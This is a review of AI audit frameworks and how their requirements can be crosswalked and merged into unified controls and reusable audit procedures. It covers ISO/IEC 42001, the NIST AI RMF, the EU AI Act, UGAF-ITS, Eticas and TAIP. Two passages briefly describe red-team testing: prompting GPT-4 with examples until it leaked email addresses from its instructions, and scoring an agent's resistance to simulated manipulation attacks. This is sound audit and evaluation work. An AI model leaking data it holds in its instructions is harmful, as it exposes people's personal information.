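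All four results can be correct. The certifier did not decide whether the model complied with the Act, and the accountant did not examine what loan officers can do. Two results would contradict each other only if the auditors disagreed about the same claim, judged by the same criterion. For example, the audit office and the accountant could not both be right if the office recalculated the test and found that the model had approved only 2,450 women (49%).

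Conversely, a small lender with one carefully built model might meet the Act's requirements but be refused an ISO certificate because it had never done an internal audit of its management system.

Dhiman also uses credit scoring as an example, and argues that one set of documents can serve certification, internal governance and legal conformity. The bank's test record is useful to all four auditors here, but they can still reach different verdicts. Dhiman's example is also hypothetical, so it doesn't show how much work a real bank would save.

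### A benchmark of 13 frameworks

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, compared a different set of frameworks. They found 20,973 records, screened the 19,069 left after removing duplicates, read 124 articles in full and kept 13 frameworks. Most of the articles rejected at the last stage were about using AI to carry out audits rather than auditing AI.

Each framework received a score from 0 to 5 in three areas. Governance covers how the framework turns an organisation's promises into risks, controls and thresholds. Operations covers how it collects evidence from working systems, and audit covers how it turns that evidence into a conclusion. A framework at level 1 relies on static documents. At level 3 it specifies evidence that a computer can read, and at level 4 it supports continuous, automated checking.

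| Framework | Governance | Operations | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapAI, a procedure for EU conformity assessment | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Lam and colleagues' assurance audit | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| NIST AI RMF | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ISACA's ITAF | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hybrid-DLT, which records evidence on a shared digital ledger | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| TAIP, Lupo and colleagues' own framework | 4 | 4 | 4 |

None of the 13 existing frameworks had the highest score in all three areas. The highest scores were 3 for governance, 4 for operations and 2 for audit.

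NIST's framework supplies mainly criteria and ISACA's standards mainly procedure, and their scores fit this division. The benchmark is good evidence that few frameworks supply everything an auditor needs.

The scoring is much weaker evidence about which framework is best, because Lupo and colleagues designed the scale and gave their own framework a 4 in every area. They acknowledge that the design could have favoured their framework, and point to their strict rules on evidence as a safeguard. Scoring by people with no stake in the result would be a better safeguard.

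The scores also depend on the scoring rules. A framework earns no credit for telling a company to keep a list of risks unless it also supplies a template or something similar. This counts against frameworks such as NIST's, which deliberately let organisations choose their own methods. Another rule caps the audit score at 2 if governance or operations scores are low, which may partly explain why no framework has a higher audit score.

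The scale measures readiness for continuous, automated checking, so a skilled team working by hand could still do an excellent audit with a framework that scores 1 or 2. The 13 frameworks don't include GAO's, the IIA's or ISO/IEC 42001, so the benchmark doesn't rank auditors' main choices.

### Which differences are worth keeping?

The frameworks differ partly because people use audits for different purposes. Mökander observes that regulators use AI audits to check whether a system meets legal standards, while companies use them to reduce their own risks. Others use them to decide how to deal with a company.

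A regulator considering a fine needs a definite answer about a legal duty. The bank's board needs to know what to fix and how urgently, and would learn very little from a simple pass. The right level of disclosure also varies. An unpublished bias audit is of little use to job applicants, but publishing an internal auditor's list of unrepaired security faults could help an attacker.

Other differences are accidents of drafting. One way to identify them is to ask whether any reader would lose information or protection if two bodies adopted the same wording. Nobody would lose much if ISO's "auditee" and the accountants' "responsible party" became one term where they mean the same thing. Internal auditors and accountants could also agree on one meaning for "reasonable assurance".

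The way frameworks group practices is often accidental too. GAO, NIST and ISO put similar practices under different headings. GAO even splits one subject between two practices, one on whether training data represent the population and another on bias in the data used in operation. An auditor can therefore report the same missing group under both.

Some gaps in the frameworks are due to their age. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a list of AI risks for auditors linked to 18 outside frameworks, points out that the major frameworks predate the spread of AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. A framework may therefore leave out agents only because it was written too early to cover them.

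*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* also warns that, without shared foundations, the field can't build on what it has learned and clients can't compare auditors' services. Common terms would help with both problems. But linking two requirements under one heading doesn't make them equally strict, as the bank's five-point limit and the EU's ban on discrimination show.

Differences that result from political choices are harder to classify. New York City's law leaves out age and disability after industry lobbying. The omission was deliberate, but it doesn't benefit job applicants. Aligning the law's terms with those of the other frameworks would be easy, but only the city's legislators can require the audits to cover age.

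## How can the requirements of several frameworks be merged into one set of controls?

A company that merges frameworks starts with a crosswalk, which matches equivalent requirements across the frameworks, and then writes the shared controls. The bank with the loan-scoring model could, for example, keep a single risk register for both its ISO certifier and its EU assessment. Matching the requirements is harder than writing the controls. If the bank wrongly treats two requirements as equivalent, it may believe it meets one that none of its staff have read.

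### What published crosswalks contain

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen crosswalks, which are tables that link the AI RMF to other frameworks. Outside organisations supplied most of them, and the one for ISO/IEC 42001 came from Microsoft. NIST's staff check that each crosswalk describes the AI RMF accurately. But listing a crosswalk doesn't mean that NIST endorses the other framework, or that either framework fully covers the other.

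Microsoft's table, which NIST hosts, gives the matching ISO clauses for each NIST subcategory. It uses the final draft of the ISO standard, not the published text. Three of its rows show how loose a match can be:

| NIST subcategory | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Map 5.1: identify the likelihood and size of each impact | AI risk assessment; process for impact assessment |
| Map 3.5: define, assess and document human oversight | Processes for responsible design; technical documentation; information for users |
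| Measure 2.11: evaluate fairness and bias | Assessment of impacts on individuals, groups and society |

The first match is close, but the last is weaker because NIST expects the results of a bias evaluation, while a company could write an ISO impact assessment without measuring anything. The table has no column for the strength of a match, so readers have to compare the original texts to find such differences. It also contains errors, such as a row that gives "Customers" the number that belongs to the AI policy.

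NIST (2023) worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) to publish a crosswalk between AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). NIST (2025) added another for the Generative AI Profile. IMDA announced in 2023 that AI Verify and the AI RMF "are aligned". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the 2023 table as a guide to using one framework to meet the other's criteria. A company using it this way would still have to check whether any criteria were left unmet.

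The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) covers all 38 controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, but only coarsely. A single row links seven ISO controls, from system requirements to event logs, to AI Verify checks under nine headings. An auditor can use that row to find the relevant chapter, but not to determine which check provides evidence for which control.

### Why a common hub saves work

The number of crosswalks between pairs of frameworks grows quickly as frameworks are added. Six frameworks form 15 pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2), and each pair needs its own table. If the company links each framework to one common set of controls instead, it needs only six sets of links. For 18 frameworks, it would need 153 tables or 18 sets of links. For three frameworks, it would need three of either, so a common set saves no tables.

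A hub also makes updating easier. When one of the six frameworks changes, the company has to review one set of links instead of five tables. Such reviews are needed regularly. In August 2025, for instance, a revised crosswalk replaced NIST's 2023 table for ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk management.

The hub could be an existing framework, but then any requirement with no counterpart in that framework could not be mapped to it. The AI RMF, for example, has no equivalent of the EU's declaration of conformity. A purpose-built set of controls can include such requirements.

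#### Partial matches don't chain

Suppose one framework requires a company to test for bias, a second requires tests for bias and accuracy, and a third requires tests for accuracy. The second partly matches each of the others, but the first and third have nothing in common. A company that inferred a match between the first and third because both match the second could test only for bias and assume it had covered accuracy.

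Joining two published tables can produce a link that is missing from a direct comparison. The 2023 crosswalk links AI Verify's transparency check 1.1.1 to Govern 1, a group of seven NIST subcategories, and Microsoft's table links two of those seven to ISO's control on AI policy. Anyone who joined the two tables would conclude that the transparency check helps to satisfy the AI policy control. The AI Verify Foundation's own table, which maps its checks directly to ISO's controls, instead links the transparency checks to the controls on informing interested parties, and links a different check, 12.7, to the AI policy control.

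A hub can hide the same mistake, because two requirements that each overlap with a hub control may not overlap with each other. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) reduces this risk by labelling each link between the AI RMF and its own controls. Govern 1 is a "subset of" one control, with a strength score of 10, so a company that fully meets that control should also meet Govern 1. Govern 1 only "intersects with" a second control, scored 8, so a company that meets that one may not meet all of Govern 1.

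A unified control can safely replace several requirements only if it includes everything in each of them. A company that meets the control then meets every requirement it replaces, even if those requirements differ from one another.

### How UGAF-ITS turns 154 obligations into 12 controls

UGAF-ITS is one of the most fully documented attempts to write such controls. It is a 2026 framework for AI in transport, such as cameras that detect pedestrians at a road junction. Butt and colleagues built it by combining ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and the AI RMF in five steps.

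They first broke each framework into obligations that someone could check separately:

| Framework | Starting point | Change | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 38 controls in Annex A | Added 17 from the main clauses | 55 |
| EU AI Act | About 45 duties for high-risk systems | Left out 8 on conformity assessment bodies, market surveillance and CE marking | 37 |
| NIST AI RMF | 72 subcategories | Left out 10 on organisational context and consulting stakeholders | 62 |

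It makes sense to omit the eight EU duties from a list for engineers, because they can't do a notified body's work. But a company could then meet every unified control without completing the EU's procedure.

The second step was to label each obligation with its subject area, the type of duty and the kind of evidence it needs. The labels also record who is responsible, the stage of the system's life, and whether the duty applies in the vehicle, at the roadside or in the cloud. They identify obligations that might match.

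The third step applies three tests to each possible pair:

- **Intent:** Do both obligations require the same action on the same thing?
- **Evidence:** Would one document satisfy an assessor who asked about either?
- **Strictness:** Does every way of meeting one also meet the other?

The answers determine what happens to the pair:

| Test results | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Same intent and evidence, equally strict | One control, one document |
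| Same intent and evidence, one stricter | The control follows the stricter obligation |
| Same intent, different evidence | One control, several documents |
| Same intent, but neither obligation contains the other | The control requires both |
| Same subject, different action | The obligations stay separate |

Data quality and bias show why the intent test matters. The obligations for both concern a system's data, but checking whether records are complete is a different action from looking for unfair results, so Butt and colleagues wrote a separate control for each. One data quality report can still supply evidence for both controls.

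The fourth step is to write the controls, link each one to all its sources and note which obligation prevailed. This produced 12 controls in eight subject areas. In the fifth step, Butt and colleagues linked the controls to 20 documents, such as a risk register and a technical file.

The choice of 12 controls has no special significance. When the researchers regrouped the obligations into eight controls, they could not distinguish the result from the original on any of their measures. They kept 12 because some activities, such as assessing a risk and treating it, happen at different times and may involve different people.

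#### A full match: risk assessment

Butt and colleagues use risk assessment as their example of a full match. ISO's clause 6.1 and Article 9 of the AI Act both require a company to identify and evaluate the risks of its AI, and NIST's Map 5.1 describes much the same process. One risk register could serve as evidence for all three. For a camera at a junction, the register might record how often the camera misses pedestrians in heavy rain and how badly someone could be hurt.

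The obligations do not match completely. Butt and colleagues rate them as equally strict in their table of tests, but say elsewhere that the AI Act is stricter because it requires continuous risk management throughout a system's life. ISO uses a cycle of reviews. Suppose the operator updates the register every January, and the camera's accuracy slowly declines from March as a tree grows in front of it. Waiting until the next review might be acceptable under ISO but not under the Act.

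This pair belongs in the second row of the outcomes table under their own rules. The company keeps one register either way, but labelling the pair a "full match" may lead a reader to assume that evidence accepted by an ISO auditor will also satisfy an EU assessor.

#### Neither contains the other: human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand them, intervene and stop them safely. Butt and colleagues contrast this with ISO's requirement that the company document how it manages oversight.

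Suppose two junctions have AI-controlled traffic lights. At the first, staff can switch the lights to a fixed timetable by pressing a button, but nobody has written down who may press it or when. At the second, the company has an approved procedure and training records, but the button doesn't work. Since meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee meeting the other, the unified controls must include both a working override and a documented procedure for using it.

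#### Checking the clause references

Butt and colleagues cite Annex A.15 of ISO/IEC 42001 for human oversight, but Annex A ends at A.10. Several of their other references are also wrong:

| Unified control | ISO reference given | What Annex A has there |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A.4.1 to A.4.3 | Resources for AI systems |
| Accuracy | A.9 | Use of AI systems |
| Robustness and security | A.10 | Suppliers and customers |
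| Human oversight | A.15 | Nothing |
| Supplier assessment | A.18 | Nothing (suppliers are in A.10) |

They also link data quality to NIST's Measure 2.6, which is about safety.

The human oversight example still holds after this correction, because Microsoft's crosswalk places oversight in ISO's provisions on design processes, technical documentation and information for users, which are also about documented management. But an auditor who followed the published references would not find the right provisions.

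Butt and colleagues report that 100% of their links work in both directions. Their software checks only that each link leads to another entry in their own catalogue, not that the clause exists in the standard. Only someone comparing the links with the standard itself could have found these errors, so a company should make that comparison before it relies on any merged set of controls.

### Do 20 documents really replace 37?

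Butt and colleagues estimate that a company handling the three frameworks separately would produce 37 documents: 15 for ISO/IEC 42001, 12 for the AI Act and 10 for the AI RMF. Their unified set has 20 documents, 45.9% fewer, and 16 of them serve all three frameworks.

The figure of 37 is Butt and colleagues' own estimate and did not come from a company. They compiled the list from the frameworks and judged what a separate programme would produce. They show that the result depends on this judgement, since the reduction would be 39.4% with a starting list of 33 documents and 51.2% with 41.

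The list also contains four documents that support none of the 12 controls, including the internal audit results and the EU declaration of conformity. A company that merges its controls still needs these. Keeping all four raises its total from 20 documents to 24 and reduces the saving to 35%.

Some of the remaining saving has little to do with merging frameworks. The list counts four parts of the EU's technical documentation as separate documents, and a company could put these in one file even if it followed only the AI Act. The number of documents is also a poor measure of work, because one long technical file may take as long to write as the four shorter documents it replaced.

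The four test cases were invented transport systems, each described in terms of its components and owners. The reduction was 45.9% for both a city junction with 12 AI components and a motorway, 50% for a bus corridor, and 25% for a rural junction with two components. No transport operator provided data or reviewed the cases, and no practising auditor tried the merged documents.

Butt and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that their results do not show whether a company is ready for an audit. They plan to have two practitioners independently classify 30 of the obligations and see how often the two agree. A stronger test would compare two similar companies, one with merged controls and one without, and record the hours each spent and the faults its auditors found.

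### Credo AI's Unified Control Framework

In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), who work for the AI governance software company Credo AI, start from risks instead of legal texts. They listed 50 ways AI could cause harm or create problems for a company, wrote more than 100 controls to address them, and merged overlapping controls until 41 remained. Each control addresses about four risks on average.

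They then tested the controls on Colorado's AI Act. The controls matched 13 of the 14 requirements they counted in the law. The exception was a duty to disclose any algorithmic discrimination that a company discovers in a high-risk system. They added a general control on responding to incidents, which brought the total to 42.

This test exposed a gap that the list of risks had not revealed. The new control meets the Colorado requirement only if it includes a step for disclosure, because a company could otherwise respond to an incident by fixing the tool without telling anyone.

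Eisenberg and colleagues call such details the control's configuration. For example, they link New York City's Local Law 144 to a general control on fairness testing and add the task of calculating disparate impact. An employer outside New York could use the same control with a different test. This makes the controls flexible, but much of the work of compliance then lies in writing the configuration, which the company largely has to do itself.

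The evidence for the framework is thin. The authors interviewed seven people, mainly colleagues, and used AI models to help group the risks and draft guidance. Nobody has independently assessed whether a company that adopts the controls complies with a law, and the authors did not measure how much the controls reduce risk or cost. Colorado has since replaced the law the authors used. The 42 controls can remain, but someone has to map them to the new law and check again for gaps.

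A control can be correctly linked to a requirement and still not be followed. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) warns that a company's written rules, processes and software permissions can drift apart because different teams maintain them. For example, a control may require a manager to approve every release while the software lets any engineer publish one. An auditor should therefore test the software as well as read the control.

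### Dhiman's taxonomy

Dhiman also wants one set of controls and evidence for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the AI Act, but keeps more of their differences visible. The taxonomy sorts the shared controls into eight subject areas, such as data, human oversight and suppliers. It also has five layers, which trace a general principle down to the evidence for it. Dhiman's example is protection from discrimination:

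| Layer | What the company has |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The principle that AI should not discriminate |
| Subject governed | A company policy on fairness |
| Risk | A method for measuring harmful bias |
| Controls | The duties on data in Article 10 of the AI Act |
| Evidence | A documented bias evaluation |

An engineer can read down the table to learn what to build, and an auditor can read upwards from the bias evaluation to find out why it exists. Separate layers also limit the effect of legal changes. When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, a company using the taxonomy would have had to change some dates but could have kept its method for measuring bias.

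The taxonomy's most useful feature is its separate risk verdict for each framework. Dhiman describes software that decides which medical scans a radiologist should read first. Under the AI Act, the software is high-risk because it is part of a medical device. The developer's tests under the AI RMF might show a low remaining risk, since a radiologist still makes the decision. The company's assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 might produce a third verdict. The first verdict determines the legal duties, the second helps engineers decide what to test further, and managers use the third to check whether the risk is within the company's limits.

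Dhiman is less precise about individual clauses. For human oversight, the taxonomy refers to "Annex A oversight controls", but none of the 38 controls in Annex A has "oversight" in its name. Dhiman proposes measuring the saving on real systems but has no figures yet.

### The Eticas taxonomy

The audit firm Eticas uses risks as its hub. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* has 70 risks in ten categories, linked to 18 frameworks. Eticas sorts the frameworks into three tiers, so that a link to a law carries more weight than a link to an academic list. Seven are laws or standards that a company can be assessed against, seven are reference documents such as the AI RMF, and four are research catalogues or vocabularies.

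Each link has one of five labels: exact, close, broad, narrow or related. The risk that a model leaks personal data, for example, has these links among others:

| Provision in the other framework | Match |
|---|---|
| Control on preventing leaks of personal data in AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents | Exact |
| Data privacy in NIST's Generative AI Profile | Close |
| Attacks on confidentiality in Article 15 of the AI Act | Narrow |

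The match with the AI Act is narrow because a model can also leak data when nobody is attacking it. A company that tested only for attacks would have incomplete evidence about the wider risk.

Eticas uses published results for a 2023 version of GPT-4 to illustrate how one test can serve several frameworks. Researchers put email addresses into the model's instructions and tried to make it reveal them. It revealed none when simply asked, 51% after seeing one example of such a leak, and 84% after seeing three. Eticas gave the model its lowest grade, E, based on the worst result. Eticas links the risk of such leaks to seven frameworks, and an auditor could use these figures as evidence under all of them. But the grade depends on Eticas's own thresholds, so it doesn't show whether the model complied with any of the frameworks.

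Eticas is unusually open about missing matches, a policy it calls "named gaps over weak matches". Its taxonomy covers seven of the 12 risk areas in NIST's Generative AI Profile directly and four partly. It has no category for the remaining one, intellectual property, and Eticas advises users to find another framework for it. The risk of unequal outcomes for protected groups has ten links, none of them exact. Eticas calls the link to ISO's control on impact assessment only a close match, because the risk is a harm and the control is an activity.

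Eticas has published 32 of the taxonomy's 70 risks but, apart from a few worked examples, has not published its test methods or thresholds. Another auditor can use the published names and links but would have to design most of the tests.

### Does merging hide the differences?

Merging can make unequal requirements look the same. ISO/IEC 42001 requires documented information in general terms, while the AI Act specifies what the technical documentation must contain, including training methods, data and test procedures. If a company's compliance software shows one green tick beside "documentation", a manager can't tell which of the two requirements the company has met. Dhiman criticises ordinary crosswalks for hiding structural differences, and the same criticism applies here.

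The usual reply is that a good merged control keeps its links to the original texts. Requirements with no counterpart in the other frameworks can stay separate. UGAF-ITS does this with the EU's permission to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, because ISO and NIST have nothing comparable.

Separate compliance programmes can also hide differences. If a pedestrian detector fails, three compliance teams may each write their own account of the incident without noticing that the accounts disagree. A team that merges the requirements has to read them side by side. By doing this, Butt and colleagues noticed that the AI Act is stricter on risk management.

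The objection therefore applies to merged verdicts but not to merged controls. A company can keep one risk register and still record three results for it: acceptable under ISO/IEC 42001, out of date under the AI Act, and consistent with the AI RMF. Each auditor should use the unified control as an index to find the original requirement, then judge the register against that requirement. This works only if the index is accurate, so someone other than its author should check each reference against the source.

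### Does the strictest rule burden everyone?

If a unified control always follows the strictest requirement, a company may do far more work than the law requires. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems, four of which are high-risk systems sold in the EU, and that a full EU technical file takes ten days to prepare while a simpler record takes two. Preparing the full file for every system would take 400 days. Preparing it only for the four high-risk systems, and the simpler record for the other 36, would take 4 × 10 + 36 × 2 = 112 days.

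Overly strict controls can also create audit failures, because ISO auditors may judge a company against its own procedures as well as the standard. If the company promises to continuously update the risk register for every internal chatbot and falls behind, an auditor could record a nonconformity that a more modest promise would have avoided.

Eisenberg and colleagues answer this objection by adjusting each control to its context. Dhiman similarly proposes a common core, with different sets of controls for each risk level and legal details that vary by country. The company in the example would have one documentation control with two versions and would save 288 days. It would need to classify its systems carefully, because a misclassified high-risk system would get only the simpler record.

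Applying the strictest rule everywhere is sometimes the cheapest way to comply. If one country requires a company to keep a system's logs for six months and another requires 12, keeping all of them for 12 months may cost less than running two storage systems. Dhiman notes that companies often apply the EU's rules worldwide for similar reasons. But this is a business decision, and a company that sells nothing in the EU may reasonably decide against it.

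Merging is harder when requirements conflict, because no rule is then the strictest. If one law requires a company to keep logs for at least 12 months and another requires it to delete them within six months, no single control can satisfy both. UGAF-ITS would still require both, because neither requirement contains the other, so its tests need another outcome for conflicting requirements. The company would have to store each country's logs separately or, if both laws applied to the same logs, ask the regulators which law prevails.

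## Can one audit procedure work with different sets of requirements?

An auditor can use the same procedure to check compliance with two laws on keeping logs, even when the laws conflict. The auditor reads the company's retention policy, samples its logs and reports the result under each law. Reusing a procedure works well for the general steps of an audit, such as collecting evidence and reporting on it. It is harder for tests of AI models, because new criteria often call for different tests.

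### One set of tests, two limits

Suppose an insurer's chatbot tells customers whether their policies cover a loss. A regulator allows at most 2% of the chatbot's answers to be wrong, and a contract with a broker allows at most 0.5%. An auditor randomly selects 300 questions that customers have asked, puts them to the chatbot and checks the answers against the policies. All 300 answers are correct.

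This doesn't prove that the chatbot is never wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The auditor finds the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, which meets the regulator's requirement but not the broker's.

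| | Regulator | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure rate allowed | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of 300 correct answers if the true rate were at that limit | 0.2% | 22% |
| Conclusion | Limit met | Not enough evidence |
| Correct answers in a row needed for 95% confidence | 149 | 598 |

The auditor doesn't yet have enough evidence to say whether the chatbot passes or fails the broker's test, but another 298 correct answers would satisfy the broker too. A shared procedure therefore needs a third possible conclusion besides pass and fail, for cases where the evidence is inconclusive.

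The calculation depends on the 300 tests being independent and representative. If the auditor had used ten rewordings of each of 30 questions, the results would be much weaker evidence, because a chatbot that answers one version correctly will probably answer the others correctly too.

The auditor also needs to know the criteria before choosing the sample. Suppose a third criterion limits errors to 2% for customers who write in Polish, and 30 of the 300 questions were in Polish. Even if all 30 answers were correct, they would only show that the error rate for those customers is below about 9.5%. The auditor would have to go back and test at least 119 more questions in Polish.

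### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues designed their criterion audit to work with different laws and standards. Its five steps run from scoping the system to issuing a certificate. The auditor forms a preliminary opinion on each criterion from the company's documents. Before finalising that opinion, the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by examining communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. The published report gives an overall outcome and a result for each criterion, so readers can look up a single criterion.

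For New York City's law on hiring tools, they derived 14 criteria:

| Group | Number of criteria | Example of what the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | 8 | Define which outcomes count as positive |
| Governance | 3 | Make someone accountable for the risk of disparate impact |
| Risk assessment | 3 | Identify risks related to bias |

These criteria have more detailed sub-criteria. For instance, the company must justify its choice of positive outcome, so that the auditor can judge whether interview rates or hiring rates are the better measure. The person or group accountable for bias must also have enough influence to change the product.

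The city's law explicitly requires only an analysis of disparate impact. Lam and colleagues added the other two groups because they think an auditor can't judge that analysis properly without knowing how the company manages bias. In their example, a hiring tool displays candidates over several pages, and recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. An auditor who learns this from the risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the statistics, who can then ask whether the company's measure accounts for this.

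This is a sensible addition, but a company could now comply with the city's law and still fail the audit. Another audit firm could follow the same five steps, derive criteria only on disparate impact, and pass the same company. The method sets out what happens once the criteria exist but leaves each auditor to derive them from the law, so two auditors can claim to use the same procedure and still disagree.

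Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on the law behind it. If a law is too narrow, the auditor may end up ticking boxes. Companies could also learn to game the published criteria. The researchers all worked for BABL AI, which had used the method for New York audits since 2022, so they had both practical experience and a commercial interest. They did not compare their results with those of other audit methods.

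### Sewandono's combined framework

In a 2023 thesis, Sewandono looked for a method auditors could use when there was no specific AI law to apply. Sewandono first interviewed three AI auditors at a Big Four accountancy firm in the Netherlands, each of whom had worked on about three AI audits. The auditors began each audit by identifying the relevant regulations and the risks in the client's industry, and ended by reporting on the evidence the client supplied for each question.

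Sewandono wanted to replace their improvised mix of questions with a single list. Sewandono narrowed 2,000 documents from a literature search down to nine frameworks, then added five that other publications had cited. The 14 frameworks contained 595 questions, and Sewandono labelled each one by subject, using 23 labels. Frameworks from auditors and regulators averaged 75 questions, compared with 19 for academic frameworks and 16 for those from AI companies.

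Sewandono then combined the questions under seven themes, which came from the European Commission's principles for trustworthy AI:

| Theme | Questions |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 33 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 80 |
| Privacy and data governance | 22 |
| Transparency | 21 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 33 |
| Social and environmental well-being | 13 |
| Accountability | 43 |

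The total is 245 questions, although some appear under more than one theme because the auditors wanted them wherever they were relevant. The number of questions under a theme is a poor guide to its importance. Robustness has six times as many as social and environmental well-being, partly because precise questions are easier to ask about technical matters and partly because many of the original frameworks took a technical view.

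#### Choosing what to audit

An auditor would rarely want to ask all these questions, so Sewandono proposed choosing themes by asking the people affected. The auditor first studies the client and its system, then decides whose point of view to take. People from that group rank the seven themes, and the auditor keeps the highest-ranked ones.

Sewandono tried this on Public Eye, which counts people in camera images at four places in Amsterdam. One afternoon, 20 people at one of the sites agreed to rank seven cards, one for each theme. Sewandono excluded the answers of five people who contradicted what they had said earlier in the interview, which made little difference to the ranking. Privacy, transparency and fairness ranked highest. Sewandono kept all three, judging that two themes would be too few and four too many. These three themes contain 76 of the 245 questions.

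This left out technical robustness and safety. City staff use Public Eye's counts to decide when to act against overcrowding, so a serious undercount could put people in danger. The audit might have been different if the group had included more regular visitors. The five there that afternoon ranked robustness third, while the 15 occasional visitors ranked it fifth.

Sewandono also noticed that people ranked fairness highly even though Public Eye's design left little risk of bias. The people affected by a system know what worries them but may not know where it is likely to fail, so it would be safer to let them add themes to an audit but not remove those that the auditor considers risky.

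The mock audit ended with a list of questions. The city would cooperate only if it had some control over which findings Sewandono published, so Sewandono used public information and collected no evidence from the city. The trial shows that an auditor can use the method to choose questions, but it is still unknown whether the answers would support a sound conclusion, especially as many of the questions have no pass mark. Sewandono accepts that, without specific legal rules, such an audit gives no true assurance and is closer to an outsider's report of observations.

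### Linking audits of the developer, the model and the application

A general-purpose language model may end up in thousands of products, and auditing each product from scratch would be wasteful. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three linked audits instead. Independent auditors, who need not come from the same firm, would carry out each one.

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access needed | What other auditors can use |
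|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, responsibilities and risk management | Staff, facilities, internal documents and training data | The model's intended and prohibited uses |
| Model | The model's abilities and limits before release | The model and its training data | A report on its limitations |
| Application | A product's purpose and its effects on people | Often only the product's inputs and outputs | Records of how it performs in use |

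For example, a pharmacy might build a chatbot on a general-purpose model. The model auditor has reported that the model often gets children's doses wrong, so the application auditor checks whether the chatbot refers questions about them to a pharmacist. After launch, records show that the chatbot also makes mistakes about medicines in pregnancy. The model's developer can use those records to improve the model, and the governance auditor can check that the developer has a process for doing so.

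The audits of the developer, the model and the application use different criteria. An application usually has a definite purpose, so the auditor can check it against the relevant law, such as medical rules for the pharmacy's chatbot or employment law for a hiring tool. For the developer and the model, Mökander and colleagues also want auditors to ask open-ended questions about risk, because checking compliance alone would miss too much.

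The main practical attraction is that one thorough model audit could be reused in audits of many applications under different laws. But it helps only if the model auditor tested something relevant to the application. Mökander and colleagues suggest starting with performance, robustness, truthfulness and how hard it is to extract training data from the model. One of the truthfulness tests they mention has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but they warn that a model with a high score may still be unreliable in a specialised field, so the pharmacy would still need its own tests on medicines.

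The proposal is a blueprint that has not been trialled. It also needs someone to coordinate the auditors, and Mökander and colleagues deliberately leave open who should conduct the audits. An application auditor with an out-of-date report on the model might approve a product that now behaves differently. Mökander and colleagues recommend monitoring applications continuously, which would catch some of these changes after they had affected users.

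### The Trustworthy AI Posture method

Lupo and colleagues separate criteria from procedure most completely. In their Trustworthy AI Posture method (TAIP), an auditor feeds a set of requirements into a calculation that never changes:

1. Managers make a claim about the system, such as that it protects personal data.
2. The auditor splits the claim into objectives for particular parts of the system, and lists what could go wrong with each.
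3. The auditor links each risk to tests that record successes and failures, and the organisation sets weights and minimum success rates.
4. A person or a program takes a weighted average of the results at each level and compares it with the minimum for that level.
5. The result for the whole claim is green, amber or red.

A different law would change the claim, the tests, the weights and the minimum rates, but the auditor would combine the results in the same way.

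#### The Copilot example

Lupo and colleagues demonstrate the method on a fictitious Australian firm with 2,000 staff. The firm is trying out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and an AI agent called PolicyHelper. Its board claims that both tools protect data and resist attacks, based on one of the Australian government's voluntary guardrails for AI.

| Risk | Test | Weight within the risk | Success rate |
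|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of sensitive data | Files have sensitivity labels | 35% | 78% |
| Leaks of sensitive data | Rules stop Copilot summarising sensitive files | 35% | 85% |
| Leaks of sensitive data | Logs record people's use of Copilot | 20% | 95% |
| Leaks of sensitive data | Controls on unapproved AI apps are active | 10% | 90% |
| Manipulation of the agent | The agent resists simulated attacks | 50% | 70% |
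| Manipulation of the agent | Protection against abusive prompts is active | 30% | 80% |
| Manipulation of the agent | Users need extra login checks and approved devices | 20% | 90% |

The weighted average was 85% for data leaks and 77% for manipulation. Each needed 80%, so the firm passed on leaks and failed on manipulation. Leaks counted for 60% of the overall result and manipulation for 40%, which gave 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 77 = 81.8%. This was above the board's overall minimum of 80%, so the claim was rated "Green with Exceptions", and the firm had to fix the weakness on manipulation.

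Lupo and colleagues keep the exception visible because they recognise that an average can hide a failure. But a director who glances at a green light may not read on. The result also depends on the weights. If manipulation had counted for 65% of the total, the same test results would have produced a score of 79.8%, and the claim would have missed the minimum.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must meet every applicable requirement, so strong results on data can't make up for weak security. To audit against the Act, an auditor would have to replace TAIP's averaging with a rule that the system must pass every part. The rule for combining results should be part of the criteria, not the procedure, because it can decide the outcome.

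The method also ignores uncertainty. Three of the ten simulated attacks succeeded, which TAIP records as a 70% success rate for the defence. With only ten independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the attacks' true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so a score of 81.8% looks far more precise than the evidence behind it. Lupo and colleagues suggest that later versions could take uncertainty into account.

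They ran the Copilot example with only one set of requirements, so it does not confirm, as they say it does, that the requirements can change while the procedure stays the same. A proper test would apply a second set, such as the EU's, to the same firm and record which steps had to change.

### Do existing standards already supply the procedure?

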